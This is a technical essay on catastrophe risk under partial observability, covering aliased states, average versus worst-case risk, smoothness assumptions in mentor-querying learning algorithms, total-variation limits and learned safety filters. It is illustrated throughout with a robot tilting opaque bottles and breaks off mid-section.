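# Near-identical observations with very different catastrophe risk under partial observability

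## Observations, hidden states and catastrophe risk

An agent is under partial observability when the information it receives does not determine the state of the world around it. Most robots work under this condition, and so does a program that acts on a screen of text. It becomes a safety problem when two situations look identical or nearly identical to the agent, but the same action is harmless in one and catastrophic in the other.

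In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set up a simple case in which a real robot arm holds an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The image from the wrist camera is the same in both cases until the first grains fall. Tilting the bottle spills rice if it is full and does nothing if it is empty. Spilled rice is not a catastrophe, but the same tilt could badly injure someone if the full bottle held acid and their hand were underneath.

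### State, observation and risk

The *state* is everything about the world that determines what an action will cause, whether or not the agent can see it. For the robot, this includes the bottle's angle and contents. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one moment. The robot receives a camera image, while other agents may receive sensor readings, a prompt or a screen of text. The *observation map* g takes each state to the observation it produces, so o = g(s). A *catastrophe* is harm that nobody can repair, and the *risk* r(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to one. If the liquid is acid, r(full, tilt) is 1 and r(empty, tilt) is 0. Setting the bottle down has risk 0 in both states.

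Under this definition, risk depends on the state and the action, but the agent has only an observation to go on. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their example is a robot navigating an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. At each step the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a reward and an observation, but never the state itself.

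A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and Ω the set of possible observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. If observations are noiseless and depend only on the state, O reduces to the map g. The tuple has no element for catastrophe, but one can represent it by marking some states as unsafe, as *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) does, and making them impossible to leave.

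### States that share an observation

Turn the observation map around and it gives, for each observation, the set of states that could have produced it. This set is the *fiber* of the observation:

F(o) = { s : g(s) = o }

The fiber of the bottle image contains at least two states, one with an empty bottle and one with a full one. *Aliasing* occurs when two different states produce the same observation. The term goes back to Whitehead and Ballard (1991), who used "perceptual aliasing" in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* for cases where one internal state of a learning agent represents several states of the world. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forward but whose decision to back up should depend on whether a battery charger is behind it.

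*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) illustrates this with a state that is a point on a plane with coordinates x₁ and x₂, where the agent observes only x₁. Each fiber, the set of states that share an observation, is then a vertical line, and the agent knows which line it is on but not where on it. If safety depends only on x₁, all states on a line are equally safe, so the agent doesn't need to know x₂. But if safety also depends on x₂, a line can contain both safe and unsafe states. Aliasing is therefore a problem only when a fiber contains states that differ in risk for an action the agent might take.

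Aliasing prevents an agent from acting differently in states it cannot tell apart. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy so that the agent must make the same choice after identical histories of observations and actions. The paper gives an example with five places in a row and a goal in the middle. The agent observes its distance to the goal but not which side it is on, and each attempted move succeeds half the time. If it ties one fixed action to each observation, it will walk the wrong way from one of the sides and never arrive. Tossing a coin at every step gets it there in 10 steps on average, and remembering what it has already tried reduces the average to about 4.7. Both methods work because a wrong step only delays the agent; if a wrong step were a catastrophe, the agent would have no chance to correct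 it.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Since risk belongs to states, an agent that wants a number for an observation has to combine the risks along the fiber somehow. One way is to weight each state by its probability, given the observation, and add up:

average risk: avg(o, a) = Σ P(s | o) · r(s, a), summed over the states s in F(o)

Another is to take the largest value on the fiber:

worst-case risk: worst(o, a) = max r(s, a), over the states s in F(o)

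Suppose a storeroom holds 1,000 identical opaque bottles, of which 999 are empty and one holds acid. The robot picks one at random to tilt over the hand. The average risk is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, and the worst-case risk is 100%. Both figures are correct, and a better camera image of the outside of the bottle would not change them. If 500 of the bottles held acid, the image and the worst-case risk would stay the same, but the average risk would rise to 50%. Calculating the average risk therefore requires knowing how common each state is, which cannot be learned from a single observation. In the data that Kim and colleagues collected, the bottle was empty in half of the trajectories. A robot that took its probabilities from data like those would overstate the average risk in the first storeroom by a factor of 500. If acid were rarer in the data than in the storeroom, the robot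 would understate the risk.

Much of the planning literature controls average risk. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* defines safety as keeping the probability of reaching unsafe states below a chosen constant, and Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, in *RAO*, plan under "chance constraints", which also bound the probability of a violation. An agent that learns from experience may learn an average even if its designers didn't want one. Whitehead and Ballard had a learner estimate the value of an internal state that merged two world states, while it mostly followed the optimal policy. The estimate settled between the true values of the two world states, too high for one and too low for the other.

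Worst-case reasoning doesn't need probabilities. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses belief supports, the sets of states that are still possible. If some policy is sure to succeed from a given support, it is also sure to succeed from any smaller support inside it. Ruling states out can therefore never raise the worst-case risk of an action, but it can easily raise the average risk. In the first storeroom, ruling out 900 empty bottles raises the average from 0.1% to 1%.

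The worst case needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which states are possible. If every imaginable state counts, a disastrous one can be found behind any image, so every action has a worst-case risk of 100% and the number is useless. Mootz and colleagues therefore take the worst value only over the states on the fiber that the system can reach from its starting conditions. Any score that certifies safety from the representation alone must lie at or below that value. Sensor noise makes it harder to decide which states to include. If a noisy sensor could, with some tiny probability, produce any reading in any state, the strict fiber of every observation is the whole state space, and someone has to choose a cutoff, which brings probability back in a smaller role.

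### Belief

The weights P(s | o) above use one observation. An agent with a memory can do better, and the object it needs is a *belief*: the probability it assigns to each possible state, given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b), summed over all states s

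The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability one third on each of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.1 on the first square and 0.45 each on the second and fourth. After it tries east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The three squares still look identical, but the agent now has good reason to think it is in the last one. A belief can therefore separate states that share an observation,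 provided their histories differ. It does not help with the bottle if the robot has only ever had images of the outside.

To compute average risk from a belief, replace P(s | o) with b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues do the same with reward, and they remark that the agent then appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones. That condition matters a lot for risk, because a belief computed from a wrong model can make the average look arbitrarily low.

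A belief also needs a list of states to assign probabilities to. In classical control, an engineer writes that list, and the agent can keep a probability for a quantity it cannot see. Kim and colleagues call such a quantity a known unknown. When a system learns its own description of the state from data, the description may omit a quantity that never appeared in the data, which they call an unknown unknown. If the system cannot represent a bottle as full, it cannot assign any probability to a full bottle, however carefully it updates its belief.

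### Distance and steepness

So far the two observations have been identical. Often they differ slightly, and to reason about "slightly" one needs a distance d(o₁, o₂) between observations. For images it might be the average change per pixel, for text the number of words that differ. A quantity f satisfies a *Lipschitz condition* with constant L if it never changes by more than L times the distance:

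|f(o₁) − f(o₂)| ≤ L · d(o₁, o₂)

L is a limit on steepness. Such conditions are attractive because they let evidence about one input apply to nearby inputs. Local generalization relies on the same idea: it assumes that a supervisor's action for one input is nearly as safe for any similar input.

Suppose two observations are a distance e apart and their risks for the same action differ by D > 0. The Lipschitz condition requires D ≤ L · e, so L must be at least D/e. If D stays fixed while e shrinks toward 0, the smallest permissible L grows without limit. At e = 0, no L satisfies the condition. The difference in risk is then between two hidden states that produce the same observation, so risk is no longer a function of the observation. Taking the average or worst case over those states makes it a function again, but replaces their two risks with a single number.

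Suppose a grayscale image has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and changing four pixels from black to white raises the risk from 0 to 1. Measured as average change per pixel, the distance between the two images is 4/4,096, or about 0.001, and L must be at least 1,024. Measured as straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, it is √4 = 2, and L need only be 0.5. The size of L therefore means little unless one knows which distance it refers to. With either distance, the smallest L that allows this jump also allows risk to go from 0 to 1 between any two images that differ by four fully changed pixels or more. Nearly every pair of images a robot will meet differs by that much, and for those pairs the condition rules out no difference in risk.

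### Absent, tiny or discarded

Two states that differ in risk can cause an agent to fail in several ways, which people often confuse with one another. The bottle example illustrates all of them.

If the bottle is opaque, the observation contains no information that distinguishes the two states, so g(s₁) = g(s₂). No computation on this one image can separate them, however large the model or the training set. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as another sensor, an earlier observation or a person who knows which state it is.

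If the bottle instead has a narrow transparent strip, the acid shows up as a faint line a few pixels wide. The two images now differ, so g(s₁) ≠ g(s₂), but the chosen distance between them, d(g(s₁), g(s₂)), is small. A classifier could in principle tell them apart perfectly. Any argument that relies on nearby observations having similar risk fails, though it might work with a different distance that gives the strip more weight.

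In the last case, the bottle is clear glass, but the agent acts on a compressed version of the image. An *encoder* E is a learned function that turns an observation into a short list of numbers, the *latent* z = E(o). If g(s₁) ≠ g(s₂) but E(g(s₁)) = E(g(s₂)), the camera captured the difference and the encoder *discarded* it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that an encoder can keep enough information for average reward or image reconstruction and still lose what is needed to predict a hazard. They use "state aliasing" more broadly, for any internal state that fails to separate situations, whatever the cause. Reserving "aliasing" for observations makes it easier to tell sensor faults from encoder faults.

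A latent z also has a fiber, the set of all states that map to it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show that each of these fibers is a union of fibers of the observation map, so an encoder can merge groups of states that the sensors kept apart but can never split a group that the sensors merged. Their test scenes include two camera images that differ only in the position of a block, and the same push of a ball is dangerous in one and safe in the other. If the planner's encoder leaves out the block, a second encoder that reads the same image can still detect it, but a second encoder would not help with the opaque bottle.

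*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) calls a latent model faithful only if, among other things, no two states share a latent. Safety does not require this, since merging two states does no harm when every available action carries the same risk in both. Nor can any encoder meet this condition when the sensors cannot distinguish two states.

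## What a smoothness assumption promises, and where the proof uses it

An agent that never sees exactly the same input twice has to apply what it learned from one input to others. The local generalization assumption allows it to do so. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses this assumption to prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its supervisor, called the mentor, while asking for help less and less often. The proof uses smoothness in only one step, and near-identical inputs with very different risks undermine that step.

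### Survival as a product

The setting is online learning, so the agent's mistakes count while it is still learning. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows it the action π^m(x_t) they would take. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before, so the risk is one minus the payoff. The agent learns only from the mentor. It never sees payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

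The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T rounds. Standard online learning adds payoffs up instead, and asks only that the average loss per round go to zero. That is too weak here. An agent that gives up 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds has an average loss of only 0.1%, but it survives with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total loss to vanish, and define regret as

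R = log ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − log ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

If the regret is R, the agent's chance of survival is e^(−R) times the mentor's, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 is about 99% as likely to survive as the mentor. As T grows, the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor should both go to 0. The mentor may be imperfect, and an agent that copies a reckless mentor also has no regret, so low regret only guarantees that the agent is about as safe as its mentor.

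### The inequality

Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for every round and every two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance. Both payoffs are for the same input x. The first is for the mentor's action at x, and the second is for the action the mentor would take at x′. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray: if it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

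The inequality restricts only pairs of inputs for which the mentor acts differently, so it is not quite a Lipschitz condition on risk. A mentor who sets every bottle down satisfies it with any L, however sharply the risk of tilting changes from one image to the next. But if payoffs satisfy a Lipschitz condition with constant L and the mentor always picks the best action, local generalization holds with constant 2L.

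Suppose the bottle with a narrow transparent strip is held over someone's hand, and a mentor tilts empty bottles and sets full ones down. The images of the empty and the full bottle are a small distance e apart. At the image of the full bottle, setting it down has payoff 1 and tilting it has payoff 0, so the inequality requires L to be at least 1/e.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. The class may be infinite, so the agent first picks a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each one the same weight. Each round then goes as follows:

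1. With probability p, the agent asks the mentor. It lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently, and takes its proposed action from a policy that fits the answer best.
2. If it did not ask, it picks a candidate policy at random, with probability proportional to weight, and that policy proposes an action.
3. The agent searches its stored inputs for those where the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest. If that distance exceeds a set radius, or if there is no such input, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the input with the answer.
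4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm. This version learns only from rounds when it asks the mentor. The third step ignores stored inputs where the mentor did not take the proposed action, because those inputs are no evidence that the action is safe.

The query radius and the probability p depend on the number of rounds T and the number of dimensions n of the input:

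radius = T^(−2/(2n+1)), p = T^(−1/(4n+2))

The agent has to know T to set them, but it does not have to know L.

### The bounds and the step that uses smoothness

The theorem also needs the class of policies to be simple. One measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. If it is finite, the theorem holds provided the inputs are spread out: no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, allows an adversary to choose every input. With d for either dimension and D for the largest distance between two inputs the agent meets, the bounds for two actions are, up to constant factors,

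expected regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

expected number of queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + D^n)

Under the Littlestone condition, the bounds do not depend on σ. The regret bound applies to the difference between the two sums of payoffs. Logarithmic regret shrinks at the same rate, with a constant that depends on the mentor's worst payoff. As T grows with n fixed and D bounded, regret goes to 0 and the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

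The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the loss from each. With Hedge, the proposed action differs from the mentor's in at most about T^(1/(2n+1)) rounds, leaving out d, σ and logarithms. This part of the proof relies on the simple policy class and the random queries, and does not use smoothness.

The distance check limits the cost. If the agent acts without asking, it has a stored input x′ within the radius for which the mentor took the same action. The agent's action is therefore π^m(x′), and local generalization gives

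μ_t(x_t, y_t) ≥ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − L · radius

The proof uses smoothness only here. Multiplying the two limits gives T^(1/(2n+1)) · L · T^(−2/(2n+1)) = L · T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, that is about 100 mistakes with a loss of at most 0.0001 · L each, or 0.01 · L in total.

Suppose the agent has stored the image of an empty bottle, which the mentor tilted. An image with a faint line of acid then arrives, within the radius of the stored image, and Hedge proposes tilting. The distance check finds the stored image and allows the tilt. It would do the same on the hundredth such image, so it never sends this catastrophic input to the mentor. Only a lucky random query or a better proposal from Hedge can prevent the accident. The theorem still holds, because no mistake can cause a loss greater than 1, and the theorem's limit on that loss, L · radius, is above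 1 when L is at least 1/e and e is smaller than the radius.

In one dimension, a longer run solves the problem. Suppose the input is the size of a spot, scaled so that 10 mm is 1, and the safe action changes between 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which are 0.01 apart on this scale. In a run of 100 rounds, the radius is 0.046, so the agent treats the two inputs as alike. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the radius is 0.002, so the agent asks. Since L stays fixed while T grows, the radius eventually falls below any gap.

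### What happens without each assumption

Smoothness is not enough by itself. To show this, Plaut and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and toss a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action has payoff 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as L allows. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

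Each wrong guess carries very little risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes many of them. With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, it guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1/400,000 each, and survives with a probability of about 32%. With a billion rounds, a million queries and 32 million sections, its survival probability is about 2%. The mentor survives with certainty in both cases.

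Any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T has worst-case regret of at least order L · √(T / (queries + 1)), which grows without limit, and its worst-case chance of survival goes to 0. The coin tosses can produce any pattern of actions across the sections, so no finite VC dimension covers the policies for all T. The positive result therefore needs a simple policy class.

An appendix drops the smoothness assumption but keeps the simple policy class. The payoff is now 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so the agent must make no mistakes. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The mentor takes one action on one short subinterval and the other action everywhere else. Policies of this kind have a VC dimension of 2, which makes them easy to learn when some mistakes are allowed.

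With 100,000 sections and 10,000 queries, the agent can ask in at most a tenth of the sections, so there is at least a 90% chance that it never asks in the special one. In a million rounds, about ten inputs will fall there. Taking the usual action on those inputs is catastrophic, but if the agent tries the unusual action in a section it hasn't asked about, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section. As T grows, the probability of catastrophe goes to 1 for any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues conclude that some assumption is necessary, and they mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative to local generalization. The example is an extreme form of the problem with the bottles, in which the usual action is catastrophic for a small group of inputs and nothing nearby gives a warning.

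### Raw images

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288. The number of dimensions appears in every exponent, with these results:

| Dimensions n | Growth in T that halves T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Query radius for T = 1 million | Share of rounds with a random query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.1 million times | 0.27 | 72% |
| 100 | 2^201 times | 0.87 | 97% |
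| 12,288 | 2^24,577 times | 0.999 | 99.97% |

The number 2^24,577 has 7,399 digits, and it is an underestimate because it leaves out the factor log T. With that factor, the regret bound rises with T until T passes e^24,577, so for any run that could actually take place, running longer makes the bound worse.

If pixel values go from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.999 is badly suited to images. Suppose the acid appears as a line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, and changes each of the 60 values there by 0.1. The distance from the image of the empty bottle is then √60 × 0.1 = 0.77, so the distance check allows the tilt. If a lamp brightens every value by 0.01, the distance is √12,288 × 0.01 = 1.1, and the agent asks for help. Choosing a smaller radius by hand would lose the guarantee, because the proof only covers radii down to T^(−1/n), which is also 0.999 here.

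The algorithm would still stay safe, by having the agent ask the mentor almost every time. The last column of the table shows that the agent would act without asking in at most about 280 of a million rounds, so it would be far from self-sufficient. The query bound does not prevent this, because D can be as large as 111 for such images, and D^n then has about 25,000 digits.

These are all upper bounds for one algorithm, so they do not prove that every algorithm is this slow. The same paper has a second algorithm for one-dimensional inputs where the mentor's action changes only a limited number of times along the line. It divides the line into buckets, asks the mentor once in each, and splits any bucket it uses often. With about T^(5/6) queries, its regret is of order T^(−2/3), compared with about T^(−1/3) for the first algorithm at a similar number of queries. Real images also do not fill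 the whole 12,288-dimensional space. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) mentions that low intrinsic dimension could improve bounds of this kind, but does not prove this.

### "Some embedding need only exist"

Plaut and colleagues reply to the objection that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. In their theorem, an input can be any encoding of the agent's situation, and the agent does not need to know the encoding. Its algorithm uses the input space only to find the distance to the nearest stored input. The algorithm therefore requires only that some suitable embedding, a map from inputs to points in space, exists and that the agent can obtain distances in it. They suggest that an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar an input is, could supply these distances.

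*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, applies this reply to the X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps for any spot over 3 mm, local generalization may fail when size is encoded as a single number. A better encoding would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

This answers the objection about distance well. For the bottle with a transparent strip, an embedding could give the acid line its own coordinate and stretch it until the two images are far outside the radius, so that the agent asks. The embedding might also have 10 dimensions instead of 12,288, which would help enormously. But someone still has to supply the distances, and a detector that gives a large distance wherever the mentor's action changes already contains much of what the agent was supposed to learn. The follow-up concedes that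 its algorithm relies on perfectly computed distances, and compares this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which it calls a major open problem. Whether a learned representation could provide such distances is a separate question. Stretching also increases the query bound. If every distance in a 10-dimensional embedding becomes ten times longer, the bound's D^n term grows by a factor of 10 billion.

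The reply does not help with aliased states. If the full and the empty bottle produce the same image, every embedding maps them to the same point, so the distance between them is 0, which is within any radius.

The inequality does not expose the problem either. The model lets payoffs change from round to round, so tilting can have payoff 1 in a round with an empty bottle and a payoff close to 0 in a round with a full one. But the mentor's policy π^m assigns one action to each input. For two identical inputs, the left side of the inequality is therefore 0, and local generalization holds. If the mentor's action for this image is to tilt, an agent that tilts has zero regret, even in the rounds when acid pours out. (A mentor who could see inside the bottle would give different answers for the same image, and the theorem does not cover such a mentor.)

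### Learning without a mentor, and irreversible dynamics

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor and let the agent abstain. In each round, the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for following the policy is Lipschitz continuous and is positive at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input. The agent abstains whenever an input is more than roughly log T from the origin. It divides the remaining space into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and follows the policy in each cube until the average reward there is clearly negative. If all inputs are too far from the origin, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that goes to 0.

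Smoothness again limits how harmful a mistake can be, because the reward falls by at most L per unit of distance from the origin. But this agent learns that a cube is harmful only by acting in it. Before giving up on a cube, it also allows for the reward to vary within the cube by L · √n times the side length. For raw images and a million rounds, the sides are 0.999 long, almost the full range of a pixel value. The agent would keep acting in a cube until the average reward there fell below about −111 · L. Liaw and Plaut point out that their bound is most meaningful in low dimensions, and that real rewards may not be smooth.

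The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues keeps the mentor and adds reward and lasting consequences. In the first paper, regret compares the agent's actions with the mentor's on the inputs the agent meets. Once the agent has steered into a situation where every action is equally bad, it adds no further regret. The follow-up instead compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would earn acting separately from the same starting point. In its example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. If the mentor takes the first and the agent takes the second, the agent's regret is T − 1, close to the maximum.

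Its main theorem is that total regret and the number of queries can both grow more slowly than T, without resets and with infinitely many states. The proof first converts a learner that receives the mentor's answer in every round into one that receives it only in randomly chosen rounds. It then adds the distance check, as before. The third step is to show that if an agent's catastrophe regret goes to 0 in every environment that the assumptions allow, its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret. Local generalization now also requires that the probabilities of the next state under the mentor's actions for s and for s′ differ by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

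The dependence on dimension remains. The radius is now T^(−1/(n+1)), which is still 0.999 for raw images and a million rounds. Regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which the paper calls "only barely sublinear" for large n. The paper suggests that initial data could improve the bounds, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space with queries.

The follow-up assumes that the agent observes the full state. The algorithm receives the state s_t in every round, and the paper lists "total observability" among its limiting assumptions. The theorem would apply to the opaque bottle only if the robot's input included the bottle's contents.

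## Hidden state: one observation, two levels of risk

If a robot cannot tell full acid bottles from empty ones, it will pour out acid if it always tilts them and be useless if it never does. An inequality quantifies this trade-off for every policy without assuming smoothness, and it also covers sensors that reveal a little about the hidden state.

### The two-state limit

Suppose the world is in state A or state B, and the agent can go ahead or wait. Going ahead is safe in A and catastrophic in B. Waiting is safe in both but achieves nothing. A policy gives each observation o a probability q(o) of going ahead. If the sensors produce o with probability P_A(o) in state A and P_B(o) in state B, then

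P(go in A) = Σ P_A(o) · q(o)

P(go in B) = Σ P_B(o) · q(o)

A good agent would make the first number large and the second small. How far apart they can be depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the observations that the two states produce. Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam’s method*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes:

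TV = max |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|, over all sets S of observations

TV is 0 if both states produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. To separate the two numbers as far as possible, the agent should go ahead on exactly those observations that are more likely in A than in B. The difference is then TV, and no other policy can do better. So P(go in A) − P(go in B) ≤ TV, and since P(go in A) = 1 − P(wait in A),

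P(wait in A) + P(go in B) ≥ 1 − TV

As an example of the two-state limit, suppose TV is 0.05. If the agent may go ahead in B at most 1% of the time, it must wait in A at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 94% of the time. If it goes ahead in A half the time, it must also go ahead in B at least 45% of the time.

The 94% is a minimum, and the true figure depends on which images account for the 5% difference. Suppose 5% of the images of an empty bottle show light shining through it, and no image of a full bottle does. The robot can tilt whenever it sees the light and 1% of the time otherwise, so it waits for 94.05% of the empty bottles. Now suppose instead that 5% of the images of a full bottle show a wet cap, and no image of an empty one does. TV is again 0.05. The robot can avoid tilting wet-capped bottles, but 95% of the full bottles have dry caps, so it can tilt dry-capped bottles only about 1.05%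 of the time. It therefore waits for 98.9% of the empty bottles. When the acceptable risk is this low, an occasional sign of safety reduces this waiting much more than an occasional sign of danger does.

For the opaque bottle, the total variation distance (TV) between the observations in the two states is 0, so a robot that tilts at most 1% of the full bottles also tilts at most 1% of the empty ones. Acting at random only lets the robot choose how to divide its errors between the two states. The limit applies to the risk given state B, so it does not depend on how common B is.

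Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version of the limit for a gate that checks actions proposed by an unverified program, such as a learned policy or a language-model planner. The gate can err by admitting an unsafe action or by being less useful than the task requires. They don't claim to be the first to address identical observations, which control theorists had already studied. They add a bound on how much error is unavoidable when observations are only partly distinguishable, without assuming any particular kind of sensor noise.

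### Why more training does not help

The derivation holds for any q, from a table with two entries to a neural network with a trillion parameters. Training changes q but not P_A or P_B, which depend on the world and the sensors. A model that is too small or has seen too little data may do worse than the limit. Training can bring it closer to the limit but never past it.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, call a limit fundamental in this sense: it holds whatever form the policy takes, however engineers produced it, and however much computation they had. Their own limit is on expected reward, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. For a single decision,

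best reward ≤ the largest p for which D(p, R⊥) ≤ I(o; s)

R⊥ is the best reward a robot can expect without any observation, I(o; s) measures how much the observation reveals about the state, and D measures how far apart two probabilities are. Several choices of D work, as long as I(o; s) is defined using the same one.

Suppose half of the bottles are full, and the robot earns 1 for tilting an empty bottle or setting down a full one, and 0 otherwise. If it acts without looking, its expected reward is 0.5. With total variation as the measure, D is p − 0.5 and I is TV/2, so the best possible expected reward is 0.5 + TV/2, or 0.525 when TV is 0.05. The two-state limit gives the same answer, because two error rates that add up to at least 0.95 have an average of at least 47.5%.

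Some tasks are safe even with a useless sensor. Majumdar and colleagues also analyse a robot in a row of five squares, with a goal in the middle and lava at one end. From any square outside the lava, moving left, right, right takes the robot to the goal without touching the lava. With a sensor that reports squares at random, this sequence earns 3.425 on average over five steps, close to their upper bound of 3.5. A robot that always knew its square would earn 4.1. The blind robot loses some time but stays safe, because one plan is safe and useful from every starting square. Moving the bottle over a sink before tilting it would have the same effect. The two-state limit applies only when no such plan is available.

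Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change P_A and P_B, and the data can also be misleading. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) gives an example in which an action keeps a system safe with probability 1 if a hidden variable is 0, but only 0.1 if it is 1. Recorded data greatly overstate how safe the action is when a controller uses it. This can happen if the person who made the recordings could see the variable and took the action only when it was 0. The action then looks perfectly safe in the data, no matter how many recordings are made. An agent that takes this action without seeing the variable, and meets both values equally often, stays safe with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Similarly, someone who knows which bottles hold acid and tilts only the others would record thousands of tilts without an accident.

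More observations can help if each one adds some evidence, because TV then applies to the whole series. But if both states produce the same series however the agent probes them, TV stays at 0 and, as Wan and colleagues point out, no number of observations makes the agent both reliable and useful.

### Early results on aliased states

Researchers studying learning agents encountered this problem in the early 1990s. In an example by Whitehead and Ballard, a row of seven places leads to a goal, and the agent should always move right. Its sensors can't distinguish the third place from the sixth, so it overestimates the value of the third, which is farther from the goal. From the fourth place, going back to the third then looks better than going on to the fifth, so the agent learns to turn round. Even if it starts with the best policy, further training leads it away, and it keeps switching between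 policies. Whitehead and Ballard let the agent also choose where to direct its attention and learn which views avoid such confusions. This solution works for a restricted class of tasks in which actions have predictable results.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that merging two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Their two states produce the same observation but require opposite actions. In each state, the right action earns R and leads to the other state, while the wrong action loses R and changes nothing. Suppose R is 1 and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that sees the state earns 10 in total. An agent that always takes the same action earns at most −8, because it is right at most once. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 0 on average.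 These totals grow in proportion to R, so the loss has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no basis for the general hope that learning methods degrade gracefully when some of the state is hidden.

An agent that alternates between the two actions earns at least 8. If its first action is wrong, it loses 1, and every later action matches the state of the world. As in the earlier example with five places in a row, this works only because the first mistake is not a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues point out that memory also creates a problem, because a stored belief can go out of date and the agent may then plan around a hazard that has moved.

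### Invisible now, or visible only afterwards

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, another version of the paper with the opaque bottle, tested how hidden state affects a learned *safety filter*. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it with a backup action if it judges it unsafe. Theirs work inside a *world model*, a simulator learned from recorded images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a latent z, a second network predicts the next latent after an action, and a classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the classifier judges it unsafe. In the wax and hot-plate tests below, the filter then learns a value for each latent:

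V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(next latent)] }

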